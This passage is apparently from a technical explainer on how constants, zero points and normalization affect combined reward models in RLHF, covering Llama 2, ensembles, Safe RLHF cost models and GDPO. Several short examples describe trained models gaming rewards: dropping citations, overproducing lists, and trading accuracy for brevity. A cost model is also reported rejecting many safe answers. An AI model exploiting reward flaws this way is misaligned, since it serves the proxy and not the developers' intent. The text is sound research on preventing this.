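A constant can also change the ranking if one reward model scores only some of the answers and the program counts a missing score as zero. Suppose a citation checker scores only answers that cite sources. An answer with citations gets 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 from the checker, for a total of 1.8, while an answer without citations gets 1.5 for helpfulness and nothing else. Subtracting 1 from all the checker's scores lowers the first total to 0.8 and leaves the other at 1.5. The language model being trained now gets more reward by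 leaving out citations, much as an agent with negative rewards does better by ending the episode. The designer can avoid this by choosing a value for missing scores and shifting it by the same constant.

Some developers use each answer's lowest score across the models, so that a good score can't make up for a bad one. If answer A scores 3 and 1 and answer B scores 2 and 2, the minimums are 1 and 2, and B wins. Adding 5 to the second model's scores changes the minimums to 3 and 2, and A wins. The second model no longer affects the result, because its scores are now higher than the first model's for both answers.

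If the reward switches between models at a cutoff, the result depends on the zero points of both models. For example, an answer's reward might be its helpfulness score if its safety score is at least 0, and its safety score otherwise.

| | Refusal | Detailed but risky answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and helpfulness scores | 2 and 1 | −0.5 and 3 | |
| Reward | 1 | −0.5 | Refusal |
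| Reward after adding 1 to safety | 1 | 3 | Risky answer |
| Reward after subtracting 2 from helpfulness | −1 | −0.5 | Risky answer |

Adding 1 to the safety scores lets the risky answer pass the cutoff. Subtracting 2 from the helpfulness scores instead leaves the risky answer below the cutoff, but an answer that fails the safety test then earns more reward than an unhelpful refusal that passes it.

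Meta used a rule of this kind to train Llama 2, a language model it released in 2023. The reward was the safety score if developers had marked the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score. If a sigmoid produces that scale, adding 1 to the raw safety scores would cause answers to unmarked prompts that used to score as low as 0.06 for safety to be rewarded for helpfulness instead.

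### Ensembles with different zero points

An *ensemble* combines several reward models for the same criterion, in the hope that they make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the minimum and median of the models' scores are meaningless if each model has its own constant for each prompt. The average avoids this problem because it is a weighted sum. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average to penalize disagreement brings the problem back, since for two models the result is the lower score.

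Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants during training by adding a small penalty proportional to

(score of the preferred answer + score of the other answer)².

If a model scores a pair of answers 12 and 11, subtracting 11.5 from both scores gives 0.5 and −0.5, which keeps the predicted preference the same and removes the penalty. All the models learn from the same pairs, so their zero points become comparable. But a pair of excellent answers to one prompt and a pair of terrible answers to another both end up centered on zero. Models that learn from labels on single answers, such as whether a summary is factually correct, don't need this penalty because the labels already determine the constant.

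Eisenstein and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models in their experiments. To test them on summarization, they had a language model write many summaries of each text and kept the one with the highest score. According to a larger reward model, the summary chosen by the average of five separately pretrained models beat one from the starting model 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a typical single model. The ways of combining scores generally differed little in performance, and the average was usually at or near the top. Taking the minimum was worse overall, even after controlling for the constants.

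A common zero point doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake. In the human comparisons used to train helpful assistants, about 8% of answers were lists. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble's average score, the share rose to roughly 50%, because the models all scored lists too highly.

### Good on every criterion

Wang and colleagues avoid depending on the arbitrary zero by choosing a reference value for each prompt and each criterion. One way is to pick a reference answer and use its score. They subtract the reference value from the answer's score, apply the logarithm of the sigmoid function, and only then add up the criteria:

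u = log sigmoid(r₁ − reference₁) + log sigmoid(r₂ − reference₂) + …

Adding a constant to one model's scores for a prompt raises a response's score and the reference answer's score by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, sigmoid(r − reference) is the probability that a person prefers the answer to the reference answer. Wang and colleagues define an answer as good on a criterion if a person would prefer it to the reference answer on that criterion. They assume that, for a given prompt and answer, the judgments on different criteria are independent. The probability that the answer is good on every criterion is then the product of the separate probabilities, and u is the logarithm of that product. If the penalty for drifting from the reference model has a weight of 1, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its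 probability under the reference model times its probability of being good on every criterion.

The independence assumption can fail. If two criteria each have a probability of 0.5 and the judgments always agree, the probability that both are good is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.25.

A plain sum lets a very high score on one criterion make up for a poor one on another. In an example from the paper, one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two criteria, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Both answers' raw scores add up to about 4.39. The transformed sum favors the first answer, which has an 81% chance of being good on both criteria, compared with 45% for the second.

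The transform also limits the reward for improving an answer that is already good. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and a drift penalty weight of 1, training multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10. With transformed scores, the factor is only 1.01.

The result therefore depends on where the designer sets each reference value. In the next example, answer A scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and answer B scores 1 for each. The table gives the probability that each answer is good on both criteria.

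| Helpfulness reference | Harmlessness reference | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.53 | B |
| 2 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 | A |
| 0 | −3 | 0.91 | 0.72 | A |

Raising the helpfulness reference from 0 to 2 reverses the preference, because B is no longer helpful enough. Lowering the harmlessness reference to −3 also reverses it, because both answers then pass easily on harmlessness, so the preference depends on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues therefore use the reference values instead of weights.

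### Tests of the transformed sum

Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as reference answers only for harmlessness. Such a refusal isn't helpful, so for helpfulness they used a reference score that only 15% of the starting model's answers to the prompt would exceed. They estimated this score by sampling 64 answers to each prompt and training models to predict the average and spread of the scores.

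They then trained a small language model with PPO to be both helpful and harmless. An answer counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both criteria. They compared the transformed sum with a weighted sum of raw scores, using the best of nine weights. The transformed sum won more often at every level of drift from the starting model, and the weighted sum's results got worse when the drift was large. The transformed sum also did better when they drew up to 191 answers from the starting model and kept the one with the highest combined score.

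Selecting among finished answers requires no further training, so this result suggests that the combined score itself was better. But the definition of a win favors the transform, which rewards answers for exceeding a reference on both criteria. A developer willing to trade some harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness might judge the answers differently.

In a further test on helpfulness alone, neither part of the method worked by itself. Subtracting the reference value without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as the theory predicts, because the reference is constant for each prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference gave worse results than using raw scores. This uses zero as the reference for every prompt, although a score of zero means something different for each. If zero is far above the available scores, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line and has little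 effect. If zero is far below them, the reward stops rising while the answers still need improvement.

Their combined tests used the starting model's median reward, not the reward of a refusal, as the harmlessness reference. This removes the arbitrary constants, but it makes "good" mean better than the model's usual answer. If the model usually answers a dangerous question with harmful instructions, slightly less harmful instructions can still score above the reference.

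### A cost model with a labeled zero

People can supply an absolute level by labeling individual answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) trains a *cost model*, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers and should give positive scores only to unsafe ones. The model learns from the usual comparisons, here of which answer is more harmful, and from a "safe" or "unsafe" label on each answer. An answer with cost C adds −log sigmoid(C) to the training loss if labeled "unsafe" and −log sigmoid(−C) if labeled "safe".

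The labels determine the constant, which can't be determined from comparisons alone. If a safe answer has a cost of −1 and an unsafe one a cost of 1, their labels add 0.63 to the loss. Adding 3 to both costs leaves their difference at 2, so the comparison's part of the loss stays the same, but the labels' part rises to 2.15. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, where the cost is zero.

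They then train the language model to maximize

helpfulness score − λ × cost,

and adjust λ as training proceeds. It rises when the average cost, plus a safety margin, is above zero, and falls when it is below. With a fixed λ this is a weighted sum, so adding a constant to all costs would change nothing. With an adjustable λ, adding 1 to an average cost of −0.5 would make λ rise instead of fall, and the model would become more cautious than the designer intended. The average also allows serious exceptions. Costs of −3, −3 and 5 average −0.33, even though one answer is clearly unsafe.

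Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The later rounds also added prompts that researchers had written to provoke unsafe answers, so the adjustable λ doesn't explain the whole drop. But Dai and colleagues also compared the adjustable λ directly with seven fixed values, and none matched it. A cost model that learned only from labels was also much less effective at reducing harm.

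Researchers have since varied the constraint. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) sets the limit on average cost to zero, which loses no generality if the designer subtracts the intended limit from every cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also treats zero as the line between harmless and harmful, and seeks a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text.

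In 2023, Ted Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a separate threshold for each of several reward models and trained under those constraints. Wang and colleagues note that finding these thresholds requires ground-truth judgments of quality, which the learned scores can't provide.

### Can comparisons overwhelm the labels?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that mixing comparisons and labels is unreliable. Five safe answers to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels. They claim the comparisons can therefore push the most harmful of the safe answers above zero, into the unsafe range.

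This depends on how often each label counts. The loss in *Safe RLHF* counts both answers' labels in every comparison, so the label of an answer in four comparisons counts four times. Suppose the most harmful of five safe answers has a cost of 0 and the other four have costs of −1. Each comparison with one of the four pushes the most harmful answer's cost up with a strength of sigmoid(−1), or 0.27, for a total of 1.08. Its label pushes the cost down with a strength of 0.5 if counted once, which is too weak to offset the comparisons, but 2 if counted four times. More generally, no comparison with a safer answer can push the cost up with a strength above 0.5 when that cost is 0, so the repeated labels keep it at or below zero if the costs can vary freely.

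In practice, a cost model may still put its zero in the wrong place. Pandit and colleagues had the *Safe RLHF* language model answer 1,000 of their own prompts. The *Safe RLHF* cost model classified 94 answers as safe, and people agreed on 86 of them. A new cost model, trained only on labels, classified 786 as safe, and people agreed on 714. The original cost model therefore rejected at least 628 answers that people considered safe. Pandit and colleagues found that it reacted to words such as "dangerous" even when they appeared in a refusal.

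On data more like its training data, the cost model's labels were right 95.6% of the time in the first round and about 85% in the next two. So a boundary that human labels place correctly for one set of prompts may be wrong for another.

The new method also adds a penalty only when the average cost exceeds the limit, so making answers even safer earns nothing extra. In human comparisons with *Safe RLHF*, its win rate was 59% for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. Because the method changes both the cost model and the penalty, these results don't show how much of the improvement came from learning only from labels.

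### Normalizing each reward before adding

Even if the constants cancel, rewards with different scales can combine badly. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, notes that when normalization comes after the weighted sum, rewards with a large spread can dominate even if the others have substantial weights.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, identify another problem with normalizing the sum. Suppose two answers each get 0 or 1 on two criteria, and the first answer fails both. The totals are 0 and 1 if the second answer passes one criterion, and 0 and 2 if it passes both. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in either case (using the sample standard deviation), so an answer that passes both criteria gets the same advantage as one that passes only one.

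GDPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation separately for each reward, then adds the results and rescales them across the whole batch. Before the rescaling, if one response passes both criteria and the other passes neither, their advantages are 1.41 and −1.41, twice as large as when the first response passes only one. Ordinary GRPO already cancels constants added to the rewards in this setting, so GDPO's benefit comes from how it scales the rewards.

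Separate normalization also discards how far apart the scores were. In a group of two answers, scores of 1.01 and 1.00 on a criterion give the same advantages as scores of 3 and −3. A trivial difference in format can then offset a large difference in correctness.

Liu and colleagues trained a small language model to use tools. It received one reward between −3 and 3 for how correct its tool calls were, and another of 0 or 1 for whether its output had the right format. The table gives averages over five runs.

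| Training method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model improved its tool calls but never learned the format, which fits the concern that rewards with a larger scale dominate.

### Supplying an acceptable level

Normalization makes rewards comparable in scale and average, but the normalized rewards don't show whether any answer is acceptable. Suppose a safety score below zero means that an answer is unsafe, and four answers score 8, 7, 6 and 5 for one prompt and −5, −6, −7 and −8 for another. After normalization, both groups have advantages of 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16, so training reinforces the least unsafe answer to the second prompt as strongly as the best answer to the first.

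Making one reward conditional on another can provide the missing level. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The model quickly learned to write short answers at the expense of accuracy. Lowering the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows the results on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

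| Length reward | Training method | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Only for correct short answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only for correct short answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO reduced the loss of accuracy, but the model exceeded its original accuracy only when training combined GDPO with the condition. Correctness is a clear cutoff here because a program checks the answers. A condition on a learned helpfulness or safety score would need a cutoff that means the same thing for every prompt.

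With the condition, adding a constant to the length reward matters again, because wrong answers get zero whatever their length. The table shows GDPO's advantages, before the batch rescaling, for a group of three answers. In the last two columns, the designer has subtracted 1 from the length reward before applying the condition.

| Answer | Length reward | Total advantage | Length reward after the shift | Total advantage after the shift |
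|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.15 |
| Correct and long | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |

After the shift, a long correct answer has the same advantage as a wrong one, even though GDPO normalizes both rewards. Giving wrong answers a length reward of −1 instead of 0 would restore the original advantages.
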